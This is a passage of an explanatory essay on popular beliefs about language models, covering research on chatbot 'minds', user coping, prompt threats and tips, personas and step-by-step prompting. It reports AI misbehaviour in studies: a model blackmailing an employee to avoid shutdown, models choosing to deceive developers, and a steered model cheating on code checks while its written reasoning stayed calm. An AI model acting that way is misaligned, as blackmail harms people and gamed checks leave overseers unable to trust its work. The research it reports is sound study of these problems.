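Only the companion video changed these ratings. People who watched it rated cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, at 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Their ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, were no higher. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had inferred more than the video said.

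The effect was modest. A rating of 2.15 out of 7 still means that most viewers attributed little emotional life to models. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, having just watched a video about AI companions. A higher rating can also be correct, since one of the cognitive capacities was "doing computations", which language models do.

The machine video explained how a model produces text, but it did not lower the ratings. People can apparently learn about the mechanism and still think that the model knows and remembers things. The two may be consistent, since "remembering" could just mean using what someone typed earlier in the chat.

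In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, whose answers could be right or wrong, and consistent or self-contradictory. One answer contained the claims that it was possible to scuba dive at a sunken city and that the authorities had banned diving there.

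The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it didn't make people agree with Theta more often. Overall, participants gave Theta's answer 85 per cent of the time when Theta was consistent and 62 per cent when it contradicted itself, a drop of 23 points. Among those who had watched the machine video, the drop was 30 points, from 87 to 57 per cent. So the machine video made people more careful with bad answers, though it didn't change their beliefs about the model's mind. A campaign could therefore stop people treating chatbots as minds without making them better at spotting errors, or teach them to spot errors without changing their beliefs about chatbots' minds.

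Both experiments measured what people thought or did within minutes of watching a single video. Outside the laboratory, people hear conflicting messages for years and use chatbots in between. Using a chatbot may also affect what people believe about it. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who worked with Theta before rating the capacities gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't yet used it.

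### How users absorb failures

Long-term users see a lot of evidence against any simple theory. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for an hour each in 2025. Thirty-five used language models, and 35 described models making things up. The researchers found a cycle in which a failure exposes a risk, and the user finds a way to reduce it and then a reason to accept what remains. A new failure starts the cycle again.

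Most of the changes were to students' methods. For example, 31 students checked answers against other sources, and 22 had stopped using models for particular tasks. One student stopped asking for research papers because the model kept making up fake ones, and finding the real ones took as long as searching without it. These responses make sense whatever causes the model to produce fake papers.

A doctoral student who used ChatGPT for statistics noticed that a graph didn't change when the data changed. The model had written a function that, in the student's words, "generated what it knew I wanted to like see". The student went back to documentation and made the model a last resort, but still described it as knowing what its user wanted. Checking the code was a good idea whether the student meant this literally or as a figure of speech.

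Twenty of the 36 students switched between treating the model as a machine and treating it as a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework" that could not be trusted, but also thanked it, called it "he" and felt bad about being rude to it. Viana and colleagues argue that this switching is a deliberate strategy, since seeing the model as a machine keeps expectations low and seeing it as a person makes it easier to forgive mistakes and keep going.

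If so, users can explain away almost any result. They can blame a wrong answer on the machine's probabilities or forgive it as a human slip. Bill, Kempton's valve theorist, did something similar with his parents' thermostat. But the interviews can't show that switching between these explanations keeps people using the tool, because all but one of the students were still using it. The researchers would have needed to compare them with people who had given it up. Some of the students may just have been polite out of habit.

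Apologies from the chatbot may also help people move past a failure. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates had exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were a better predictor of greater use the following week than any type of completed task. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when the chatbot acknowledges a failure and corrects it.

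Another possible explanation is that the students who complained, which usually prompts a chatbot to apologise, were going to continue anyway. But students who often reworded their prompts or expressed frustration were more likely to stop, so persistence alone doesn't explain the pattern. Whatever the cause, an apology is poor evidence that the chatbot will do better next week, because apologising doesn't change its weights.

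### Models trained on text about AI

A theory about dogs can affect a dog only by changing how people treat it. Language models, however, learn from text that includes news, research and fiction about AI, so what people write about AI can influence how later models behave.

Anthropic's researchers came across this possibility while investigating why some models used blackmail in tests. In one fictional scenario, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an employee plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the short public version of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96 per cent of runs.

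The full version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the later stage of training hadn't covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. It treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might. The researchers think it probably learned these expectations from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, although it still misbehaved often when it was.

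They then tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave) and on fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, models first trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage through further training with rewards.

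This shows that text about AI can change how a model acts in situations the text never describes. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour at least as well without any stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

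A more direct test is to change the original training text, as *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did with four small models. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents, which described badly behaved AIs for one model and well-behaved AIs for the other. Each model then chose between a good action and a bad one, such as deceiving its developers, in thousands of situations. The table gives the percentage of bad choices each model made before any training as an assistant.

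| Training text | Questions covered by the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

A model choosing at random between two options would pick the bad one 50 per cent of the time. The scores of 45 and 51 per cent are both close to that, so they don't show a strong preference for bad behaviour. The extra documents about bad AIs also had no effect on the other questions. Documents about good AIs produced the clearest result, a large improvement that carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. Removing text about AI also helped, but less.

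Much of the improvement lasted after all four models received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary one. But the model with extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, which counts against the idea that stories about evil AIs produce evil AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away. Choosing between two written options is also an easier test than acting well over a long task.

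Both teams changed what models learned about how AIs behave, but neither tested theories about how AIs work. If enough people write that chatbots look up their answers in a database, a future model may be more likely to repeat the claim, but this won't change how it produces its answers.

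## Threats, tips and emotional appeals in prompts

Many prompt writers believe that a language model tries harder if they offer it money, threaten it, or tell it how much the answer matters to them. This would mean that a model normally holds back some effort and can be persuaded to use it. Anyone can compare the answers to a question sent with and without the extra phrase, but a quick comparison is very likely to mislead.

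### The $200 tip

In December 2023 the programmer Theia Vogel joked online about ChatGPT asking for a tip for checking some code. According to Mauran's *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, another user wondered whether tipping would improve its performance, so Vogel tested it. Vogel asked for a piece of code and either refused to tip or offered $20 or $200 for a perfect solution, repeating the experiment five times. According to Search Engine Journal, the answers were 2 per cent shorter than those to the plain request when Vogel refused to tip, 6 per cent longer for $20 and 11 per cent longer for $200.

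A worker who wanted the money would produce results in the same order. But Vogel measured only length, and a longer answer may just contain more padding. Some users did care about length at the time, and were complaining that a new version of GPT-4 left out code they had asked for.

A bigger problem is the number of runs. Take again the model that answers correctly six times in ten and the user who adds a useless phrase, but let the user run each version five times and count the right answers. To find the chance of a tie, take the probability of each possible score from nought to five, square it, and add up the results:

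0.010² + 0.077² + 0.230² + 0.346² + 0.259² + 0.078² ≈ 0.25

In the other 75 per cent of cases, one version wins. Since the two are equally good, the new version wins half of those cases, or about 37 per cent of the total. If 1,000 people each try a useless phrase, about 370 will see an improvement they can post. About as many will see their phrase do worse, but they have less reason to tell anyone.

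Now suppose the phrase really does help, and raises the success rate from 60 to 65 per cent. In a comparison of five runs each, it will look better about 44 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing an improvement multiplies the odds that the phrase helps by 0.44 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.2, which is hardly worth knowing. The estimate of roughly 1,500 runs of each version to detect such a rise comes from a standard formula:

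(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the phrase has no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement when it is real. The formula divides by the square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs.

People may also threaten a model after an unusually bad answer, when the next answer would probably have been better anyway, just as a dog tends to behave better after its worst day.

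### Picking the winner

In 2023 Max Woolf, a data scientist, was struggling to make a chatbot follow a long list of rules, and it obeyed perfectly once he told it that it would die if it didn't. In 2024 he tried to measure the effect. He asked GPT-3.5 for stories exactly 200 characters long and generated 100 for each of many rewards and penalties. The rewards included money, concert tickets and world peace, and the penalties included fines, death and the loss of all its friends.

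Tips of $500 and $100,000 brought the stories closer to the target length, but a tip of $1,000 made them too long on average. A death threat worked better when written in capitals. When Woolf combined rewards with penalties, the best pair was a promise of true love and a threat that all the model's friends would leave. For most single incentives, though, the difference from the plain prompt was small enough to be due to chance.

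Woolf then had GPT-4 write a short news article under each of 100 combinations of incentives and used GPT-4 again to grade the articles. The grades showed no visible pattern. The highest-scoring combination paired two incentives that had each done badly with the stories. Woolf called the results inconclusive, though he still suspected a real effect.

When someone tries 100 combinations, one will score highest even if none has any effect. This problem also affects the best-known research in favour of emotional appeals. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote 11 sentences based on psychological theories, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to prompts for 45 tasks on six models. They called the method EmotionPrompt and reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on the Instruction Induction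 tasks and 115 per cent on the tasks from BIG-Bench. They described the sentences in terms of folk psychology, as a way to regulate a model's emotions and tap its "intrinsic motivation".

The table gives the average scores of the six models with instructions written by people.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples in the prompt | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
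| Instruction Induction, five examples in the prompt | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench (a human expert scores 100) | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

The reported improvements match those from the best sentence, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results. The 115 per cent figure appears to be the average of two very different gains, with most of it coming from program-generated instructions that had hardly worked before. The best sentence raised the BIG-Bench score by 17 per cent with human-written instructions and by 213 per cent, from 2.39 to 7.47, with program-generated ones.

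The best of 11 sentences can appear to improve a prompt even if none of them has any effect. Suppose someone tests 11 such sentences on 100 questions, and the model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right. Chance will typically move each sentence's score about 5 points from 60, and the highest of the 11 will on average be almost 8 points above 60. A fair test would use one set of questions to choose the best sentence and another to score it.

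The averages are more trustworthy. With no examples in the prompt, three of the six models scored lower on average with the added sentences, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96. With five examples, all six scored higher, by about 2 points on average. This is the best support for EmotionPrompt in the scores, though some of the sentences contained more than emotion. The one that did best on BIG-Bench also asked the model to rate its confidence and briefly explain its reasons, and that request might help even without an emotional appeal.

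### Wanting the money

The belief's most prominent endorsement came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, on a panel in Miami in May 2025. When a host told him that getting "sassy" with Gemini, Google's model, seemed to work, Brin answered that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", according to The Singju Post's transcript. Laptop Mag's *We don't circulate this much* quotes him as specifying "physical violence" and mentioning threats to kidnap the model. Brin may have seen results that outsiders haven't, but he doesn't say in these remarks which models improved, at what, or by how much.

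If such phrases do work, the folk explanation is that the model wants the tip or fears the violence. Another explanation is that the model has learned to continue text. In its training data, people who wrote that a question was urgent, or offered a reward for a solution, may have tended to get longer and more careful replies. The same words in a prompt would then make a careful reply more probable, even if the model wants nothing.

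If a model wanted money, it should respond at least as well to a larger tip. If it has only learned which replies follow which requests, a believable offer might work better than an absurd one, because it looks more like the real offers in the training data. Vogel's results rose with the size of the tip, which fits a desire for money, but Woolf's did not. The differences may have been due to chance, so neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

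The training-data explanation is plausible but unproven. A direct test would train one model on text that includes urgent requests with careful replies and another on text without such exchanges, as Tice and colleagues did when they varied the text about AI in their small models' training data.

An emotional phrase may simply work as an instruction. "You'd better be sure" can prompt a model to check its answer, and capitals can mark which of 20 rules matters most. If so, a calm request to check the answer should work just as well.

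### The Wharton test

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, tested threats and tips with far more runs in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*. They used two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and a set of 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro with ten options each. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with a PhD in the subject get only 65 per cent of them right.

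One study compared a plain prompt with eight others. Two offered tips, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Three made threats in case the model got the question wrong, one to kick a puppy, one to punch the model and one to report it to HR. Another said the question was important to the user's career. The seventh was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it was right in all 100 trials. The longest told the model that it was an expert who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its own work, and that it would earn a billion dollars for doing well.

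The team tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They asked each model every question 25 times under each wording, which made 4,950 runs per model and wording on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

On average, threats and tips made almost no difference. Testing eight wordings on five models gave 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark. Five of these were statistically significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each. So wording sometimes mattered, but seldom in the way the belief predicts. The email sharply lowered scores for some of the Gemini models because they replied to it instead of answering the question.

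The clearest success was the story about the mother with cancer, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points. It had no comparable effect on the other models. The prompt combined a payment, a death, an expert role and a strong hint to check the work, so nobody can tell from this result which part helped.

The test was large, but the margin of error in one comparison was about 2.5 points either way, so the test could have missed a general gain of a point or two. Anyone who claims that ordinary threats and tips produce a larger gain has to explain why the test didn't find it.

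### When a phrase works on one question

Changing the wording hardly moved the averages, but it could raise the success rate on a single question by up to 36 points or lower it by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help with which question.

Some of these swings may be due to chance. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting a question right, its scores on two sets of 25 runs will differ by 36 percentage points or more about 1.5 per cent of the time. With 198 questions and eight alternative wordings, a few such gaps should appear even if wording has no effect.

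An earlier report from the same team gives better evidence that the effect on single questions is real. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran each GPQA question 100 times under each wording on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Some prompts began with "please" and others with "I order you". GPT-4o did up to 60 points better with "please" on some questions, and up to 60 points better with "I order you" on others. With 100 runs of each wording, chance typically produces a gap of 7 points at most, so it can't plausibly explain a gap of 60. Over the whole set of questions, the differences cancelled out.

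This can happen when a model gives two answers almost equal probability. The March test used a temperature of zero, so the model was meant to pick the most probable token every time. If the right answer is slightly ahead, a trivial change to the prompt may put a wrong one ahead, and most of the runs will then change together. The same change may do the opposite on another question. A word that shifts the probabilities at random can therefore have a large effect on single questions and none on the average.

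Someone who says that a threat fixed their prompt may be right about that prompt. A company that sends nearly the same prompt thousands of times a day could find a useful phrase by trying enough of them and checking the best one on new cases. Even if that phrase were a threat, the company wouldn't have learned whether models respond to threats in general, because "please" might work better on the next task.

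### The choice of measure

The March report also shows that a model's measured performance depends on what counts as success. The researchers ran each question 100 times, so they could require a right answer every time, allow about as many errors as a careful person makes, or accept a simple majority. The models did best under the majority rule and were hardly better than guessing in most conditions under the strictest one.

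The scoring rule can also change the apparent effect of a phrase. Suppose a phrase raises a model's chance of success from 45 to 55 per cent on every question. The average score rises by 10 points. If a question counts only when the model gets it right in at least 51 of 100 runs, the share of questions it passes rises from about 13 to 82 per cent. If the model has to be right all 100 times, the score is practically zero with or without the phrase. Three people using different rules could therefore honestly report a modest gain, a large gain and no effect from the same runs.

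A prompt can also seem to improve a model's answers when only one measure of quality is reported. Li and colleagues tried their sentences on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from models. With the original prompt, 77 per cent of replies from a model called Vicuna were true and 32 per cent were informative. When they asked in the prompt whether that was its final answer and suggested another look, 100 per cent were true but none were informative.

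### Effort that a multiple-choice test can't see

Defenders of tips can fairly object that Vogel's claim was about length, while the Wharton tests were multiple-choice. A model that picks A, B, C or D has little opportunity to write a fuller answer. A phrase might make an essay more thorough or a program more complete without making the model more accurate on physics questions.

The best evidence for this comes from another part of the EmotionPrompt research. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 30 questions with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt, and 106 people rated the answers for overall quality, truthfulness and responsibility. The answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9 per cent better on average. However, the raters saw only one answer of each kind per question. More raters can judge those 60 answers more precisely, but they can't show how much a second set of answers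 would have differed.

In one of the two clear failures, the answer to the emotional prompt used words like "completely" and "will not", where the other answer used "generally". The researchers suggested that phrases such as "You'd better be sure" had made the model sound more certain, and a reader could easily take that tone for greater care.

People can also ask for effort directly. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, published in April 2025, recommends reminding the model during long programming tasks to keep going until the problem is solved, to use its tools to look things up instead of guessing, and to plan each step. OpenAI reports that these reminders raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by close to 20 per cent. It didn't compare them with a tip, but the result shows that a prompt can make a model do more work without promising it anything.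 A tip that produced longer code might have worked as an indirect request for complete code.

### Tests on newer models

The other common reply is that the Wharton team tested old models. Several later tests used newer ones, and their results do not support the general claim.

In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar tested polite and rude versions of 50 questions on GPT-4o. Very rude prompts scored 84.8 per cent and very polite ones 80.8, a gap of 4 points, or two questions. They repeated the test in February 2026 and reported scores of 82.6 and 82.2 in *Mind Your Tone* (2026).

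They then put 570 questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, to four models in seven tones. The threatening prompts included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." In the flattering ones, they told the model it was never wrong. The table gives the percentage of right answers over ten runs for four of the tones.

| Model | No prefix | Polite | Flattering | Threatening |
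|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | 81.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | 73.0 | 60.5 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered the scores of three models, one of them by 11 points. They raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 points, so Brin's claim held narrowly for one of his own company's models. But every other tone also raised that model's score slightly compared with no prefix, and a polite request added half a point. Part of the small benefit may come from having any opening sentence.

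Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, and that it sets off safety checks in GPT-5-nano which use up its capacity for thinking. They admit that this is conjecture. Their main evidence is that response times on Flash Lite varied by up to 40 per cent between tones. GPT-5-nano's score may have dropped for a simpler reason, that the model sometimes responded to the threat instead of the question, as Gemini did with the Wharton email.

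Milder emotion has less effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks, using prompts that began with a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Most scores barely changed. On school mathematics problems, for instance, DeepSeek got 95.0 per cent right without an emotional sentence and between 94.6 and 95.4 per cent with one. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference on medical questions. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but none of the emotions was consistently best.

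The same researchers then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which ones had worked on similar questions. It did modestly better than using one emotion throughout, which is some evidence that effects on single questions are at least partly predictable. But the program might have done as well with a choice of six unemotional sentences, so the result isn't evidence that the emotion matters.

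Another study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), found that encouragement written by people improved accuracy by 2.2 per cent, the largest change of any emotion tested. Anger lowered accuracy by 0.1 per cent, so the study gives little reason to write angry prompts.

None of these tests covered the most capable models on sale by the end of 2026, and Zhao and colleagues point out that long conversations and open-ended writing might give different results. But the evidence that threats and tips work comes from even older models.

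### Emotion concepts inside a model

Prompts about careers and kidnapping do little, but emotion does play a part in how at least one model behaves. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to emotions and influence what it does.

Researchers at Anthropic first had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a list of numbers for each emotion, such as "afraid", that represented a direction in the model's internal activity. They could then look for that direction as the model processed other text, or add it to the activity themselves.

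These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment and their phone was almost dead, the "afraid" pattern was active just before the model's reply, although the message never mentioned fear. In a message about taking a painkiller for a bad back, changing only the dose altered the patterns.

To test whether the patterns had any effect, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model worked, a method called steering. In one test, the model had to write code that would pass a set of checks, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could admit this, or cheat by writing code that passed the checks without doing the job. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time with the "desperate" pattern strongly suppressed, and about 70 per cent with it strongly boosted. Boosting the "calm" pattern reduced cheating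 from around 65 per cent to near 10.

This makes one part of the belief plausible again. Something that works like an emotion can change how a model behaves, so it's reasonable to ask whether an emotional prompt might too. It also makes it harder to separate desire from training data as explanations. A model may learn about desperation to predict what desperate people in its training text will do, then use the same pattern when it writes as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a functional emotion and say it doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

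This research doesn't support the advice to threaten models. The researchers changed the model's internal activity directly, which a user can't do, and a threat in a prompt might have a much weaker effect or a different one. The patterns also respond to the emotions of any character, so an active "afraid" pattern could reflect the user's fear rather than the assistant's. Cheating also increased with desperation, much as a frightened employee may hand in work that only looks finished.

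That would be hard for a user to notice. In one example with a boosted "desperate" pattern, the model's written reasoning stayed calm while it cheated, and the code passed every check. If a threat ever had the same effect as steering, the person who made it would see failing code start to pass and conclude that the threat had worked.

### Advice from a model's maker

OpenAI's guide says that capitals, bribes and tips are generally unnecessary with GPT-4.1 and recommends that developers try a prompt without them first. It allows them where a particular prompt needs them, but warns that old prompts containing them may make the model follow an instruction "too strictly". This fits the idea that they work as emphasis. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than earlier models, so emphasis that was once necessary might now produce an exaggerated response.

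The guide also prints the prompt behind OpenAI's best score with GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified. The prompt contains no tip or threat, but it tells the model that it "MUST" keep going and must "NEVER" stop before solving the problem, and it calls inadequate testing the "NUMBER ONE failure mode". Without a run of the same prompt in lower case, there is no way to tell from the score whether the capitals helped.

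## Expert personas and "think step by step"

Guides to prompting have long recommended giving the model an expert persona, such as "You are a world-class physicist", and adding the words "think step by step". Researchers have found little sign that expert personas make answers more accurate, on older models or newer ones. Adding "think step by step" helped older models with arithmetic and logic, often a great deal, but it does much less for models that now reason without being asked.

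### The expert inside the model

The theory behind persona prompts is that a model has absorbed the knowledge of physicists, lawyers and accountants, and that naming a profession makes the model use the matching knowledge. *How to Prompt Claude Fable 5*, a guide on the blog of the software company MindStudio, makes assigning a role its first rule and attributes the effect to the huge amount Claude has internalized.

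Naming an expert in the prompt may no longer add anything, because developers train chatbots to give good answers to everyone. It is a more sensible idea for a model with only the first stage of training. Such a model has learned to continue text, and text that begins like a physics professor's answer probably continues correctly more often than text that begins like a guess on a forum, so the model might need a hint about whose answer to write. For a persona to improve a chatbot's answers, some of the model's knowledge would have to stay unused until the user names an expert.

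Anthropic itself used to teach the theory. In an earlier guide, it promised "enhanced accuracy" in complex legal and financial work, and told users that the right role could turn Claude into "your virtual domain expert". It illustrated this with two reviews of a software licence. When the user only asked about risks, Claude listed a $500 cap on damages and concluded that the agreement seemed standard. When the user told Claude it was the general counsel of a large technology company, Claude called the same cap grossly inadequate and advised against signing.

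In the second prompt, the user not only assigned a role but also explained that the company wanted the software for its core data infrastructure, and asked for a professional opinion. Anyone who knows that a company's core data will depend on a product has a reason to object to a $500 cap, even without being told to act as general counsel. The guide's other example, about quarterly finances, had the same flaw, because the prompt that made Claude a chief financial officer also mentioned that investors were worried about spending and asked it to flag concerns. Each example also showed only one answer per prompt, which is too few to tell an improvement from luck.

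### Roles and right answers

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested the effect of the role alone. They paired each of 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with each of 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. Some prompts told the model that it was a lawyer, for instance, and others that it was talking to one. Each kind of prompt had two wordings, which made more than 1.5 million prompts per model. The models came from four families that anyone can download, and later versions of the paper include some from 2024.

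No role did significantly better than the plain question, and some did worse. For two of the models, none of the 162 roles made a significant difference. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't, as the theory predicts. But telling a model that it was talking to someone in a role worked slightly better than telling it that it had the role. The theory doesn't predict this, since a person who explains something to a lawyer need not be a lawyer.

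Zheng and colleagues also found that if they picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose sharply. But as with the best of the 11 emotional sentences, chance alone could produce such a gain. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of getting a hard question right under any given role, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 162 roles produces the right answer is

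1 − 0.95¹⁶² ≈ 0.9998

That would make the score nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues also tried several automatic ways of choosing a role in advance, including training a program to do it, but these often did no better than choosing at random.

The Wharton team that tested threats and tips later tested personas on newer models. According to Knowledge@Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the team gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one benchmark and 300 similarly hard ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. The personas were an expert in the question's subject, an expert in a different subject, a layperson, a young child and a toddler.

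Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy. They usually did no better than a prompt without a role, and the few gains were small and limited to particular models. Telling the model it was a physics expert made little difference on physics questions. Expert roles from the wrong field sometimes lowered accuracy, and Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights* reports that roles with little knowledge often did. The toddler role, for example, lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

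The toddler result makes the expert result more convincing. If expert roles had failed because models ignore roles, playing a toddler should have made no difference either, but at least four of the models got more questions wrong. A role can evidently keep a model from using information it has, but calling a model an expert doesn't help if it already answers as well as it can.

Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge@Wharton that people had assumed personas would really help when language models first came out, "but it matters less today". This suggests the advice was once right and then went out of date, but the earlier tests by Zheng and colleagues give little support for that on factual questions. They found no overall gain from personas with models going back to 2022.

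### Tone, format and focus

Benchmark scores measure how often a model answers correctly, but people often give a model a role for other reasons. Meincke still calls personas "immensely useful" for changing the kind of response a model gives. Both of Claude's reviews of the software licence reported the $500 cap correctly, but they differed in how much they emphasized it and how firmly they advised the client. A test of factual accuracy would not have measured these differences.

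This is a good defence of personas, but it is a different theory. On this account, a role is a short way of telling the model how to write and what to pay attention to, and a user could often give the same instruction directly. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) suggests asking the model to analyse a portfolio with a focus on risk tolerance and long-term growth, instead of telling it that it is a financial advisor. The direct request also shows the user what they have asked for, whereas a job title leaves the model to work out which of a financial advisor's habits the user had in mind.

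Roles can also have side effects. In the Wharton test, models assigned expertise in the wrong field sometimes declined to answer because the question was outside that field, in some cases more than 10 times in 25 attempts. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model will sometimes ignore other instructions in order to maintain its persona.

The change of tone probably helps the accuracy theory persist. A user who asks for a world-class physicist gets an answer that sounds more like one, with technical terms and a confident manner. The persona seems to have drawn out expert knowledge, even if the physics is no better.

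### Why "think step by step" worked

The evidence for the step-by-step phrase was much stronger. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from what it wrote next. For comparison, they asked the same model for the answer straight away. The table shows the percentage of questions that text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, answered correctly on five of their twelve benchmarks.

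| Benchmark | Type of question | Straight answer | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | Harder word problems in several steps | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| SingleEq | Simpler arithmetic | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub | Simpler arithmetic | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 64.6 |

A gain of 61 points is far too large to be luck, and Google's PaLM model also improved greatly on the first two benchmarks. But one of the other gains disappeared when Kojima and colleagues changed the words that asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, another set of commonsense questions, the phrase raised the score from 12.7 to 54.8 with the original wording. With the new wording, the model scored 54.3 without the phrase and 52.3 with it. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K remained after the same change.

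Adding "Let's think step by step" improved the model's answers to problems that need several steps, but did little or nothing for simpler sums and everyday knowledge. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey of prompting techniques, describes the idea behind the phrase as being that a model, "much like a human", can benefit from more detailed and logical steps. A reader could easily take this to mean that the phrase makes the model concentrate, as it might a careless pupil, but concentrating should help with most kinds of question, not only those that need several steps.

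The better explanation is that a model does more computation before answering if it writes out its working first. It uses the same number of layers for every token it writes, so it does roughly the same amount of computation whether the token is "the" or the answer to a hard problem. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, or about 14 billion operations for a model with 7 billion weights. Writing 100 tokens of working therefore adds about 1.4 trillion operations before the answer.

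The working also stores results. Suppose a baker makes 23 trays of 16 rolls, sells 118 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of five. To answer at once, the model has to do three calculations in a single pass through its layers. If it writes them out, each line needs only one:

23 × 16 = 368

368 − 118 = 250

250 ÷ 5 = 50

Once the model has written "368", that number is part of the text it reads when it produces the next line. *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (Pan, 2026) says that the written steps inform the tokens that follow. The comparison with people is partly right, because someone doing long division also benefits from having paper. But the benefit comes from the written working, and "think step by step" is only one way to get it.

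Kojima and colleagues' results support this. With eight example problems in the prompt that showed only the answers, the model scored 33.8 per cent on MultiArith. When the examples also showed the working, it scored 93.0, well above the 78.7 from the phrase alone. Adding the phrase to those examples changed the score to 92.8. On GSM8K, adding the phrase to the same kind of prompt raised the score by about three points. So even in 2022, the phrase did little when something else in the prompt already led the model to write out its working.

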